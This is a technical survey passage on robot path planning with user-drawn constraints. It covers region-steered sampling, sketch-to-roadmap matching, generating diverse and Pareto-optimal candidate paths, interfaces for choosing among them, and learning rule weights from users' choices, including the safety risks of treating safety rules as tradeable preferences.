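A grid works well for a robot that drives on a floor, but an arm with six joints would need a six-dimensional grid, which would have a trillion cells at 100 positions per joint. Planners for such robots usually sample positions instead. A probabilistic roadmap planner picks random positions, keeps those that are free of collisions, links neighbouring ones with short movements, and searches the resulting network for a route. It has difficulty finding routes through narrow passages because few random positions land in them.

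In the Region Steering method, a user helps the planner by drawing two kinds of region. The planner places no points in an "avoid" region, so it works as a forbidden region. A link between two permitted points could still cross a thin avoid region, so the planner has to check the links as well. The planner takes more samples in an "attract" region. Unlike a preferred region, an attract region affects only where the planner searches, and the finished route may not pass through it.

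The display changes an attract region from green to red as further samples there become less useful, and the planner proposes new regions around points it has trouble connecting. The planner always keeps the whole space as one of the regions it can sample, so a badly placed mark slows the search without permanently excluding a route.

The developers tested the method in five simulated environments, ranging from an apartment floor to a jointed object passing through a hole in a wall. When users could adjust the regions during planning, the method succeeded in all ten trials in each environment and took 46% to 91% less time than the fastest automatic planner. The users were graduate students in motion planning who had practised beforehand, so the results show how much good guidance helps, but not how well a warehouse supervisor would provide it.

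### Matching a sketch to stored routes

Some interfaces treat a drawn path as a request instead of a line to follow exactly. In *Extended LTLvis Motion Planning Interface* (Wei, Kim and Fainekos, 2016), the interface matches a finger sketch on a tablet to a network of points and connections, called a roadmap, that the user has already placed on the map.

The software reduces the sketch to a series of points. For each possible route through the roadmap, it measures the distance from every sketched point to the matching segment of the route, and adds up these distances:

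D = Σ dist(nᵢ, eᵢ)

Here nᵢ is a sketched point and eᵢ is the segment paired with it. The software matches the sketch to the route with the smallest total. Comparing every route would take too long, so the software goes through the sketch point by point, storing the best partial route ending at each place in the roadmap. With 29 sketched points and six places, this took 4 milliseconds. The method also allows loops, which an ordinary shortest-path search would remove.

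The user can use linear temporal logic, a formal language, to add rules about order, such as "go to the store room next, and reach the exit eventually" or "keep travelling between these two stations". The software turns these rules into a diagram of the task's stages and combines it with the roadmap. Each state in the result records where the robot is and which parts of the rules it has satisfied. A shortest-path search over these states then finds a route that obeys the rules.

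This search gives sketched routes a cost close to zero, so the planner uses them wherever it can. If a sketch crosses an area the rules forbid, the planner discards it and takes the shortest permitted route. Wei and colleagues put the rules first because someone drawing a path may not have every safety requirement in mind.

The matched route can look quite different from the sketch, especially where the user has drawn across an area with no stored routes. The interface shows it as soon as the user lifts their finger, so they can object. A small robot completed both test tasks, each run ten times in an arena of 1.85 m by 4.3 m. The team had not yet studied whether people find the interface easy to use.

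### When the rules leave no route

Forbidden regions that are each reasonable may together block every route. Chae and colleagues' checks reject an instruction that sends the robot through a closed zone, but two closures that together cut off a station do not contradict each other, so the problem appears only when the planner searches for a route. A grid planner can establish that no route exists on its grid by searching every reachable cell, but when a sampling planner fails to find a route, one may still exist.

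If the planner returns only "No route found", a user who has drawn 30 regions can't tell which ones to change. In 2012 the roboticist Kris Hauser described finding them as the minimum constraint removal problem: find the smallest set of constraints whose removal would open a path from start to goal. The planner may cross forbidden regions during this search, but it counts how many different ones it crosses. The regions to remove are those on the path that crosses the fewest.

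Here a region counts once, no matter how far the robot drives through it or how often it returns. If every region instead had a high soft cost, that cost would grow with the distance the robot drives inside the region.

Counting each region once makes the search much harder. Suppose a robot can reach a junction by a northern aisle, which crosses the loading bay, or by a southern aisle, which crosses the charging area and the canteen zone. Beyond the junction, every way to the goal crosses the charging area and the canteen zone. At the junction, the northern route has crossed one region and the southern route two, so Dijkstra's algorithm would discard the southern route. But by the goal, the northern route would have crossed three regions and the southern route still only two.

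An exact search therefore has to remember which regions each partial route has crossed. It can discard a partial route only if another one reaches the same point by crossing the same regions or a subset of them. Wilde and colleagues' participants drew between 10 and 38 rules. Ten regions have 1,024 possible combinations, and 38 have about 275 billion. Most combinations never arise on a real map, but Hauser proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Hauser also gave a faster search that keeps only one of the smallest sets of crossed regions at each point. It performs well in practice but can miss the best route, as it would at this junction.

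The smallest set of regions may still be the wrong one to lift. Opening the area in front of a stairwell breaks only one rule, but it may be worse than opening two quiet corridors, which breaks two. A site can give each region a weight, or exclude some from the search, and ask the user to approve lifting any of the others.

The search also removes whole regions when a small correction might be enough. In the 1.2 m passage, where the margins left the robot 2 cm too little space, it would propose removing one of the two forbidden regions, although the user could instead move one boundary by a few centimetres.

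## Generating candidate paths worth comparing

If the constraints drawn on the map allow any route, they usually allow a very large number, so the planner has to choose a few to show the reviewer, who can approve only those.

### Why the three cheapest paths look alike

Asking a grid planner for its three best paths usually produces three nearly identical paths. For example, a robot that moves only along rows and columns has about 138 billion equally short paths between opposite corners of an empty 1 m square of floor divided into 20 by 20 cells. The second-best path through a building therefore tends to differ from the best by only a cell or two, and the reviewer sees both as one slightly thick line.

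Road networks have a milder version of the problem. *Finding k-Dissimilar Paths with Minimum Collective Length* (Chondrogiannis, Bouros and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the three shortest routes are 8, 9 and 10 units long. The paper measures the similarity of two routes as the length they share divided by the total length of road they cover together. The first two routes share 6 units out of 11, a similarity of 0.55. If the limit is 0.5, the set can include only one of them, and the best three routes are 8, 10 and 11 units long.

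### Penalizing overlap

The simplest way to get different paths is to make the planner pay for repeating itself:

1. Find the cheapest path.
2. Raise the cost of everything on it, for example by doubling it.
3. Search again, and repeat until there are enough paths.

Each candidate takes one ordinary search, so three would take less than 0.3 seconds by Macenski and colleagues' timings. Chondrogiannis and colleagues point out a weakness: the designer has no rule for choosing the size of the penalty. Doubling the first route's cost produces a completely separate route only if that route's cost is less than twice the first's original cost. Otherwise the search returns the first route again.

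On a costmap, unlike on a road network, the method can return a second path that is almost identical to the first. The cells beside the first path carry no penalty, so the second path can run 5 cm to its left without sharing any cells. To prevent this, the designer has to penalize a band as wide as the corridor, or plan on a roadmap in which each corridor is one link.

Chondrogiannis and colleagues set a limit on similarity instead of a penalty. Their fastest method works like this:

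1. For each junction, join the shortest path from the start to that junction with the shortest path from there to the goal, and repair any result that doubles back on itself.
2. Go through these paths from shortest to longest, keeping each one that is different enough from all those already kept.
3. Stop when there are enough.

The fast method does not always find the shortest possible set of routes. Finding that set is NP-hard, and an exact search took more than 3 seconds on average on a network of only 349 junctions when the similarity limit was below 0.5. On three larger city networks, the fast method's routes were on average less than 6% longer than those of a much slower approximate method.

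A strict limit can leave the set incomplete. With a limit of 0.1 on the smallest network, the fast method found three routes for 56% of the requests, while the exact search found three for 92%. Buildings probably need a generous limit, because every route out of a room with one door shares that door. *Popularity-based Alternative Routing* (2024) reports that even on roads, requiring routes with no overlap makes trips notably longer.

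### One path for each way around the obstacles

In open space, overlap is a poor guide to whether two paths give the reviewer a real choice. Two paths 3 m apart in an empty hall don't overlap at all, but they are effectively the same option. If one path passes north of a block of shelves and the other passes south, the reviewer has a real choice even when the paths share most of their length.

Homotopy classes express this difference. Two paths with the same start and goal belong to the same class if one can slide into the other without passing over an obstacle. A planner can find the shortest path in each of several classes as follows:

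1. Draw a line from each obstacle to the edge of the map.
2. While extending a path, record which lines it crosses and in which direction, and delete a crossing if the path immediately goes back over the same line.
3. If two partial paths reach the same cell with different records, keep both. An ordinary search would discard the longer one.
4. Save a path each time the search reaches the goal with a new record, and stop when there are enough.

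*Invariants for Homology Classes with Application to Optimal Search and Planning Problem* (2012) describes a search of this type that keeps running totals instead of a list of crossings.

The computation grows quickly because n obstacles allow 2ⁿ classes of path that do not cross themselves, so ten pillars allow 1,024. *Efficient Search of the k Shortest Non-homotopic Paths* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reduces the work by comparing unfinished paths and abandoning a direction once enough better ones are certain to exist. On a map 120 m across with 600 by 600 cells, this method found the three shortest paths in 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, while an earlier method took 24 to 134 seconds.

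The definition treats all obstacles alike, so a chair leg or a speck of scanner noise creates a new class. The three "different" paths may then follow nearly the same route and differ only in which side of one or two pillars they pass. Ignoring small obstacles in step 1 would help.

A soft region creates no class, because the robot can drive through it. If the four warehouse routes all pass the same shelves on the same side, this method returns only one of them.

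A user who already has a route around the obstacles in mind can use it to steer the search. Taveras and Segarra (2024), in *Efficient Path Planning with Soft Homology Constraints*, propose an algorithm that takes a homology class the user names and returns paths from different classes, ordered by their length and how close they are to the named class.

### Trading time against broken rules

The warehouse routes trade off travel time against the number of marked cells crossed. One route dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of routes that no other route dominates. All four warehouse routes are on it because, from A to D, each route is slower than the one before it but crosses fewer marked cells.

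Planners commonly look for such routes by adding the objectives together, as in the earlier warehouse table, and repeating the search with different penalties. With a penalty of w seconds per marked cell, the totals are:

- A: 60 + 5w
- B: 75 + 2w
- C: 85 + w
- D: 90

Route C beats D only if 85 + w is less than 90, so w has to be below 5. It beats B only if 85 + w is less than 75 + 2w, so w has to be above 10. No weight satisfies both conditions, so trying more weights will not make the planner return C. The planner returns A when w is below 5, B when w is between 5 and 7.5, and D when w is above 7.5. C comes closest at 7.5, where its total is 92.5 and B and D tie at 90.

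On a graph of time against marked cells, the straight line from B to D passes through 82.5 seconds at one marked cell. C also has one marked cell but takes 85 seconds, so it lies on the slow side of that line. A weighted sum can't find C because it can find only routes on the outer edge of the front, which never lie on the slow side of a line segment joining two other routes.

A user could still reasonably prefer C. Suppose someone would accept 4 extra seconds to avoid the first marked cell but 12 seconds for each one after that, because a brief crossing hardly disturbs anyone. The totals are then 112 for A, 91 for B, 89 for C and 90 for D. C is best for this user, but D is nearly as good, so omitting C does little harm here.

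On larger maps, the gap can include every path through a particular passage. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) trace the gap to maps with more than one way around the obstacles. They balanced path length against closeness to obstacles on a roadmap of 1,000 points, using 200 random sets of weights. The weighted sum found 11 distinct solutions, while a different formula found 40, including some that went around the obstacles in a way the weighted sum never found.

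*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a cluttered indoor map, where the sum produced 15 distinct paths and the other formula produced 69. The sum could not produce the paths that ran between the obstacles. The factory system that Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues tested also models a user's preferences as a weighted sum, so it has the same limitation.

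The alternative formula, the weighted maximum, scores each route by its worst weighted objective instead of the total. If each marked cell counts as 50 seconds, A scores 250, the larger of 60 and 250. B scores 100, C scores 85 and D scores 90, so C wins. C wins for any value between 42.5 and 90, and every other route on the front wins for some other range.

This completeness makes the search harder. A weighted sum needs only an ordinary shortest-path search, but finding the best path by weighted maximum on a roadmap is NP-hard, because the search has to keep many partial paths to each point. Kalavadia and colleagues speed it up by repairing one path repeatedly:

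1. Find a rough path quickly.
2. Cut out a stretch of it.
3. Reconnect the ends with an ordinary weighted-sum search, using new weights.
4. Keep the result if it is better, and occasionally if it is worse, to avoid getting stuck. Then return to step 2.

On their largest maps with three objectives, this took 6.9 seconds per path instead of 84.5, and the paths scored on average within 2.7% of the best. Five candidates would still take over half a minute. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora instead limit how many partial paths the search stores at each point, which gave nearly optimal results in under half a second on a roadmap of 2,000 points with two objectives. Kalavadia and colleagues found that such limits reduced accuracy more with three objectives than with two.

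When routes cross only a few marked cells, as in the warehouse, a planner can search for the fastest route that crosses at most five, then at most two, one and none. These searches return A, B, C and D. The planner only has to track how many marked cells each partial path has crossed, and a user can understand "at most one" more easily than "7.5 seconds per cell". With real 5 cm cells, the counts run into the hundreds, so the planner would have to round them.

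Two other papers avoid solving the problem from scratch for every weight. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) keeps all the undominated trajectories in a single search tree and improves them together. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026), which plans routes for people in cities, uses what the user has said so far to decide where to search next. It never finds the whole front, because that can take too much computation on a city map.

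A Pareto front covers only the objectives in the formula. Suppose a fifth route takes 95 seconds, crosses one marked cell and runs along the south corridor. C and D both dominate it, so a planner would discard it. But if the other four pass the canteen and it is nearly noon, a person who works in the building might choose the fifth. Keeping one path for each major way around the building, even a dominated one, lets reviewers use information the planner lacks.

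### Choosing a path by mixing colours

A reviewer cannot usefully compare a front of 69 paths presented as a list. In *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues let people explore such a set by mixing colours. Their Adverb Palette shows all the candidate paths in grey on a map on the left, and three coloured circles on the right: red for "quickly", green for "stealthily" (out of sight of enemies) and blue for "safely" (away from obstacles). The user drags colours together to make a blend, and the map highlights the path that best matches it.

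The planner behind it uses a form of the weighted maximum, so it can find paths that a weighted sum would miss. The matching then takes three steps:

1. The software turns the blend into proportions. Two drags of red and one of blue make 67% quickly, 0% stealthily and 33% safely.
2. It rescales each path's results so that the best path in the set on each objective gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
3. It treats the blend and each path as arrows and picks the path whose arrow points most nearly in the same direction, which it measures by the cosine of the angle between them.

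If the two colours in the warehouse example stand for "quickly" and "avoid the marked area", route B has the vector (0.5, 0.6) and route C has (0.17, 0.8). A blend of one part "quickly" to three parts "avoid" gives cosine similarities of 0.32 for A, 0.93 for B, 0.99 for C and 0.95 for D. The palette would highlight C, which no per-cell penalty can produce.

The rescaling makes each path's scores depend on the rest of the set. Adding one very slow path makes the other paths' rescaled times almost equal, and the same blend may then select a different path.

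Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, tested the design with 24 people, all but one of them university students. They compared it with three other interfaces:

- **Sliders:** one for each objective, always adding up to 100.
- **Prism:** a coloured triangle in which each point stands for a blend.
- **Waypoints:** users built their own path point by point, and bars showed how it compared with the best and worst computed paths.

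Each participant watched a 19-minute tutorial and then used all four interfaces on easy and hard tasks. A written command described the path the commander wanted, such as a quick and safe one, and the participant had to find it. Hard tasks had more obstacles and objectives.

| | Palette | Sliders | Prism | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | at least 90% | at least 90% | at least 90% | significantly lower |
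| Time to answer | shortest, with sliders | shortest, with palette | longer | longest |
| Workload | lowest, with sliders | lowest, with palette | higher | highest overall |
| Ease-of-use ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |

The palette and the sliders had nearly identical workload scores on a standard questionnaire. Shaikh and Goodrich had expected the prism to do as well as the palette, but participants had trouble knowing where to click on the prism. Participants took longer on hard tasks and felt they required more effort, but were no less accurate.

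The waypoints result fits Lin and Goodrich's drone study, in which flying by hand also came last. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because those participants had to plan a path as well as choose a balance.

The accuracy scores are less impressive than they look. Shaikh and Goodrich scored each answer by the cosine between the intended blend and the one the participant selected. For a "quick and safe" command, leaving the interface at its starting blend of all three colours in equal parts would score 82%. A participant could also do well by dragging the two colours named in the command without looking at the map. The study shows that people can turn a written instruction into a blend and that they like doing it with colours. It did not test whether they would notice a bad path, or whether the palette works better than showing three paths side by side.

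Shaikh and colleagues say that the palette would not work for colour-blind people, and that blends of more than three colours become ambiguous. The sliders did nearly as well in the study and avoid both problems if they have text labels.

### How many candidates to show

The factory study showed people two paths at a time. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) showed three options, citing the limits of working memory. Its participants ranked the movements of a robot handing over objects and the gestures of a small social robot, so the result may not carry over to routes on a map, which people can see all at once. Both studies fixed the number of options in advance, so neither shows that its number is the best.

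Three candidate paths give a reviewer three pairs to compare and five give ten, so three or four paths seems a reasonable default for a routine delivery, with a button for more. If the reviewer chooses between only two at a time, the planner can also learn something about their preferences from each choice.

Another approach is to show one path and let the user adjust it. *PATH* (2026), a system for remotely driven off-road vehicles, has a setting that runs from conservative to aggressive. On the same recorded drives, the aggressive setting produced faster recommended trajectories over ground that the system penalizes more. Showing one path keeps the screen simple, but the operator has to remember the earlier suggestion to compare it with the new one. In a pilot for *Improving through Interaction*, people needed to refer back to trajectories they had already seen, so the team added a box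 for this. The first version of the palette makes such comparisons easier than its sliders do, because old blends stay on the screen.

A planner that can show only a few candidates should spread them along the Pareto front. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) starts with the best solution for each objective alone. It then repeatedly adds a solution where a user could lose the most if limited to the current set, until it reaches a fixed budget.

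### Which figures to put beside each path

Time is the easiest figure to compare, especially when given as a difference. Describing route B as "15 seconds slower than A, with three fewer marked cells" is more useful than giving its two totals. The planned time leaves out waiting for people and doors, so reviewers can ignore a difference of a second or two.

The palette's safety score can favour a path that passes closer to an obstacle. The score adds up one divided by the clearance, the distance to the nearest obstacle, for every point on the path, and a lower total counts as safer. A path with 100 points, all with 2 m of clearance, scores 50. A path with 50 points at 2 m and 10 at 1 m scores 35, so it counts as safer because it is shorter, although it goes twice as close to an obstacle. A reviewer who wants to know whether the robot will scrape a shelf needs the smallest clearance and its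 place on the map. Differences in clearance smaller than the robot's position error should not influence the choice.

Naming the broken rules is better than counting them. A reviewer who reads "crosses the loading bay for 2 m" can judge whether the shortcut matters, while "1 rule broken" could refer to the loading bay or a quiet corner. A single overall score would hide the trade-off the reviewer has to judge, and labeling one path "recommended" may lead them to accept it without checking.

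## Choosing between candidates and revising the rules

When a reviewer picks one of the four warehouse routes, they decide how the robot makes this trip. The choice is also evidence of how much the marked area matters to them, which the software can use to plan later trips.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a method for this in *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction* (2018), and the factory study with 31 people later tested it.

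### What a choice reveals

Each drawn rule has a hidden weight in seconds, which is the smallest time saving for which the user would let the robot break it. The cost of a path is its travel time plus the weights of the rules it breaks:

C(P) = t(P) + φ₁(P)w₁ + φ₂(P)w₂ + …

Here t(P) is the travel time of path P, wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and φᵢ(P) is the number of steps on the path that break rule i. In the warehouse example, φᵢ(P) is the number of marked cells the robot crosses. The method assumes that the user always prefers the path with the lower cost, so every choice gives an inequality.

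Suppose the user prefers route B to route D. Then 75 + 2w is at most 90, so avoiding a marked cell is worth at most 7.5 seconds to the user. If the user also prefers B to A, then 75 + 2w is at most 60 + 5w, so avoiding a cell is worth at least 5 seconds. B has the lowest total of the four routes for every weight from 5 to 7.5, so the user doesn't need to compare these routes any further.

The software still hasn't determined the exact weight, but this trip doesn't require it. The paper calls a set of weights that all lead to the same best path an equivalence region.

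The exact weight may matter on another trip. If a shortcut there crosses three marked cells and saves 30 seconds (10 per cell), the software can infer that the user would accept it. If it saves only 18 seconds (6 per cell), the software has to ask the user.

The same reasoning works with several rules. In an example adapted from the paper, a user has marked two areas, X and Y. The direct route crosses both and takes 40 seconds. Two other routes take 60 seconds, one crossing only X and the other only Y, and a fourth avoids both but takes 80 seconds. If the user prefers the direct route to the 80-second one, the weights on X and Y add up to at most 40 seconds. If they then prefer the route through X to the direct one, the weight on Y must be at least 20 seconds, so the weight on X is at most 20. Two answers are therefore enough to identify the route through X as the best of the four.

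### Which pair to show next

The software starts with weights so high that breaking any rule would cost more than obeying them all. In the warehouse, a weight of 90 seconds per cell is enough, because crossing a single cell would then cost as much as the whole of route D. The first path therefore obeys every rule. After that, each question compares the user's current favourite with one new path:

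1. Lower the weights as far as the earlier answers allow, and plan a path with them.
2. If the user has already seen that path, try other weights at the limits of what the answers allow.
3. Show the new path beside the favourite.
4. Add the inequality from the user's answer, and replace the favourite if they prefer the new path.

Suppose a user would accept 7 extra seconds of travel to avoid each marked cell. The software starts with route D, lowers the weight to zero and finds A. With 7 seconds added for each marked cell, A totals 95 seconds and D totals 90, so the user keeps D, and the software infers that the weight is at least 6. Planning with a weight of 6 gives B, which totals 89 seconds, so the user switches to B. The weight must now lie between 6 and 7.5, and the questions end. The second choice depended on a difference of one second, and a real person could easily have kept D.

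Wilde and colleagues extended the method to robots with several tasks. The software finds a new path for each task and asks the user about the task whose new path would save the most time. The paths being compared therefore tend to be very different at first and more similar in later questions. All the tasks share the same weights, so an answer about one task can change the route for another task that the user has never reviewed.

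The process stops when no new path fits the answers, or when it reaches a limit on the number of questions. It has to end because every answer rules out at least one path and a map has a finite number of them. In the worst case, the number of questions grows exponentially with the size of the map, but in the 2018 simulations, with 5 to 20 rules, it was between 4 and 12. The software took 23 to 54 seconds on average to find each new path, which would be a long wait for a user.

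Another way to pick the pair is by how bad it would be to choose the wrong path. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) measures this by dividing the cost of the path the robot might wrongly take by the cost of the best path. Suppose avoiding a marked cell could be worth anything from 0 to 20 seconds. If it is worth 20 and the robot takes A, the cost is 160 instead of 90, a ratio of 1.78. If it is worth nothing and the robot takes D, the cost is 90 instead of 60, a ratio of 1.5. The two ratios add up to 3.28, more than for any other pair, so the software asks about A and D first.

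Such pairs are also easy to judge because the two paths differ so much in cost. In a simulation with 18 marked areas, the software found the simulated user's best path within five questions in nearly every trial. But it had only 5 to 32 paths to choose from, and there could be many more in a real building.

### How well people judge their own rules

Learning the weights would be unnecessary if people could foresee how their rules would affect the robot's routes. In *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning* (2018), Blidaru, Smith and Kulić asked eight students to draw forbidden zones and roads on the map of a simulated warehouse. The students drew an average of 23 zones and roads each, covering about half of the map.

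One student's rules left the robot with no route from at least one starting point to at least one destination. The student didn't notice and rated their own work highly. Among the others, the three whose rules added the least distance rated themselves 7.3 out of 10, while those whose rules added more rated themselves 8.8. With eight people, this is weak evidence about ratings, but the unreachable destination is a clear failure, and software can detect it before the user saves the rules.

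The rules in that study were hard constraints. The software deleted forbidden zones from the planner's network, along with any movement against the direction of a road, so a badly placed rule could block a trip completely. In the later method, a bad rule at first only makes the trip slower, and the user can discover this by comparing routes.

### What 31 people did with the method

Wilde and colleagues recruited 31 people, including 24 from the engineering faculty at the University of Waterloo. Ten of the 31 had used the system once before. The participants drew an average of 21 rules before the questions began.

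All but one participant accepted at least one new path. People chose the new path in 44% of the questions, and they gave up the original route at some point in 62% of the tasks they were asked about. Those who had drawn more rules were more likely to give up the original route.

The study used two ratios to compare the rules before and after the questions:

| Average over 31 people | Original rules | After the questions |
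|---|---|---|
| Time ratio | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Entropy ratio | 0.881 | 0.914 |

The time ratio is the average duration of the robot's planned trips under the user's rules, divided by the average duration with no rules. At these ratios, a trip that would take 60 seconds without rules takes 109 seconds under the original rules and 93 seconds after the questions, which is 14% less.

The entropy ratio measures how much the rules narrow down the robot's possible movements. At each point on the planner's grid, the software gives every neighbouring point a probability, which is higher the less it costs to move there. It then calculates the entropy:

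H = −Σ p log₂ p

If four moves cost the same, each has a probability of 0.25 and the entropy H is 2. In an example from Blidaru and colleagues, a one-way road halves the cost of driving forward, doubles the cost of leaving the road and forbids driving backward. The probabilities become about 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 and 0, and H falls to 1.25. The entropy ratio is the sum of H over the whole map divided by the same sum without any rules. A lower ratio means the robot is more predictable.

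The original rules had lowered the ratio from 1 to 0.881, and the revision reversed a little over a quarter of that reduction. The robot became faster and somewhat less predictable. The ratio is calculated only from the map and the weights, so a person standing in an aisle might find the robot easier or harder to predict than the ratio indicates.

The 21 newcomers gained more than the repeat users, mainly because some of their original rules had slowed the robot a lot. After the questions, the two groups' time ratios were much closer. Repeat users seem to have learned from one earlier session how much their rules would slow the robot, so some of the benefit may come from seeing the resulting routes.

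The system averaged 69 on a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, compared with about 75 for graphical interfaces in general. Newcomers and repeat users gave it nearly the same score.

Almost half of the participants wanted to change their rules while answering the questions, which the system didn't allow. Some were frustrated at having to choose between two paths that both did something they disliked. Others rejected a path because it broke an important rule and a minor one together, although they would have accepted breaking the minor one alone. If such a path saves 20 seconds, the refusal shows only that the two rules together are worth at least 20 seconds to the user, and the software can't determine which of them the user cares about.

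An "edit rules" button would address the first complaint, and asking users which broken rule mattered most would address the last. Wilde's doctoral thesis, *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (2020), outlines a system in which users can correct a path or change their rules instead of choosing between two paths.

The 14% time saving needs careful interpretation because the comparison starts from routes that fully obey the rules and the software deliberately looks for faster paths to offer, so any change was likely to save time. But the final routes used the highest weights that fitted each person's answers, which keeps the estimate conservative. The study had no group that looked at the resulting routes and then simply redrew their rules, so it is hard to say how much the learning adds to ordinary editing.

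### When a safety rule has a price

The study measured efficiency and predictability but not accidents or near misses, so it provides no evidence that the revised rules were safe.

The time savings came from relaxing the rules people had drawn on the map. After the revision, the robot could cut through an area marked to avoid, drive at full speed through a slow zone or go the wrong way along a one-way road. If the rule was there because of forklifts, the user has given up somebody's protection to save a few seconds.

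Wilde and colleagues intended the method for rules that are not mandatory for safety, but the version tested in the factory study gave every drawn rule a finite weight. Participants had been told that robots must never cross the assembly line, yet if someone drew an area there to enforce this, the software treated it as a preference. Wilde's thesis goes further and describes the robot as learning from people's choices which rules it must always follow and which it may break, so a hurried click on a shortcut can affect whether a safety rule is binding.

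The screen makes this mistake easy because it shows how long each path takes and which rules it breaks, but not how likely an accident is or how bad it would be.

The software also applies a user's choice about one trip to later trips. Suppose a user accepts a shortcut that crosses three cells of the loading bay and saves 15 seconds. The software infers that avoiding a cell there is worth at most 5 seconds, and from then on it will cross the bay without asking whenever that saves more than 5 seconds per cell. If robots make 200 such trips a day, the site saves 50 minutes a day. If each crossing has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting someone, the site can expect a collision about every 500 days. A user can't notice a risk that small by comparing two lines on a map for a single trip.

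A designer can keep mandatory regions out of the learning, most simply by deleting them from the planner's network, as Blidaru and colleagues did with their forbidden zones. No candidate can then cross them, and the user gets no questions about them. The same approach works for a mandatory speed limit. The network in *Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction* has separate fast and slow links between the same two points, so a designer can delete the fast ones.

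The 2018 method also allows a designer to add known facts as extra inequalities, such as a minimum weight of an hour per cell for the area in front of a stairwell. This gives the same routes as deletion as long as an allowed route exists. Deletion is clearly better for a safety rule, because if a fallen pallet blocks the last allowed route, the planner will report that there is no route. With the minimum weight, it will send the robot past the stairwell.

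This reply answers the objection only if somebody correctly marks which rules are mandatory. The learning was supposed to spare users from judging how important each rule is, and now they have to make part of that judgement in advance. This part is easier because they only have to answer yes or no to "may the robot ever cross this area?", while setting a weight means choosing a number of seconds. Still, a person who draws 21 rules may forget to mark a mandatory one.

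Making every new region mandatory until someone releases it for trading would be a safer default. A forgotten region would then delay the robot instead of exposing people to it. The saving would probably be smaller than 14%, and some sites would have no allowed route until they released a few regions. Someone responsible for safety should decide which regions to release, and that may not be the dispatcher waiting for a delivery.

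Some rules matter only part of the time. The corridor by the canteen may be harmless at nine and full of people at noon, but its weight is the same all day, so a user who approves the shortcut at nine also approves it for noon. The site needs a separate rule for the lunch hour, which can be mandatory.

### When answers contradict each other

Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could satisfy. Others may have made mistakes that the system missed, because it could detect a contradiction only when answers about different tasks conflicted.

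In the original method, one wrong answer permanently rules out the right weights. If the user who values a cell at 7 seconds picks D over B by mistake, the software rules out every value below 7.5 seconds. It then selects D and presents no more choices.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, replace this with degrees of belief. The software assumes that each answer is correct with some probability, for example 0.9. It multiplies the belief in every path that fits the answer by 0.9 and the belief in every path that conflicts with it by 0.1, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the warehouse, route C is never the cheapest for any weight, which leaves three possible best routes:

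| Answer | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Prefers B to D | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| Prefers B to A | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Prefers D to B (a slip) | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| Prefers B to D | 9% | 82% | 9% |

The slip costs one extra question, and the next correct answer cancels it.

On realistic factory maps with 26 to 52 constraints, this approach identified the simulated user's best path within 30 questions in about 80% of trials when 10% of the answers were wrong, and in 42% when 20% were wrong. Thirty questions is more than most supervisors would want to answer, so a site with many rules and distracted reviewers can't rely on the software to find the right weights.

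A fixed error rate ignores the fact that close calls are harder. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, use a common formula in which the chance of a correct answer rises with the difference between the two paths:

P(choose A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R is the path's value to the user, which here would be the negative of its cost. Wilde and colleagues point out that the predictions of this kind of formula depend on the scale of R, which is a weakness. If two paths differ by 5 seconds, the formula predicts that the user will choose the better one 99% of the time when the designer measures cost in seconds, but only 52% of the time when the designer measures it in minutes. The designer therefore has to fit the scale to people's real answers.

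Some choices that seem contradictory are deliberate. If someone closes a corridor on Fridays, their choices will seem erratic when the software doesn't account for the day of the week. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, describes a person who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it could startle them.

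Drawn rules can combine in the same way. A user may not mind the robot speeding in an empty aisle or crossing a pedestrian area slowly, but may strongly object to it speeding through the pedestrian area. A sum of separate weights can't represent this. The designer can add the combination as a rule with its own weight, but each added rule means another weight to learn.

### Applying what was learned to other routes

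When constraints are drawn as regions on a map, a user's answers about some routes may not improve routes the user hasn't reviewed. Wilde and colleagues learned weights on one pair of start and goal points and tested them on other pairs. Good results on the first pair did not predict good results on the rest. Each weight applies to one place on the map, so comparing routes past the loading bay reveals nothing about the user's preferences near the canteen.

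Weights for general properties transfer better. Tung and colleagues tested delivery robots whose routes differed in distance, travel time and climbing. Their software samples several possible sets of weights from its current estimates, plans the best route for each set, and asks the user to compare the two routes that should reveal the most about the right weights. It also generates maps on which the routes differ more clearly, for example by turning grass into gravel.

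The software asked its questions about a made-up network of nine junctions, and the team then tested the learned weights on real street maps. With ten simulated users, it found nearly ideal routes within 15 questions, while the next best method needed about 25. Real people might find questions about imaginary streets harder to answer than questions about streets they know.

A warehouse could use part of this idea by giving all regions of one kind, such as pedestrian areas, a shared weight. With fewer weights, people would have fewer questions to answer, but one careless answer about a quiet pedestrian area would also lower the weight of the busiest one. Shared weights are therefore suitable only for regions that people have already judged safe to trade off.

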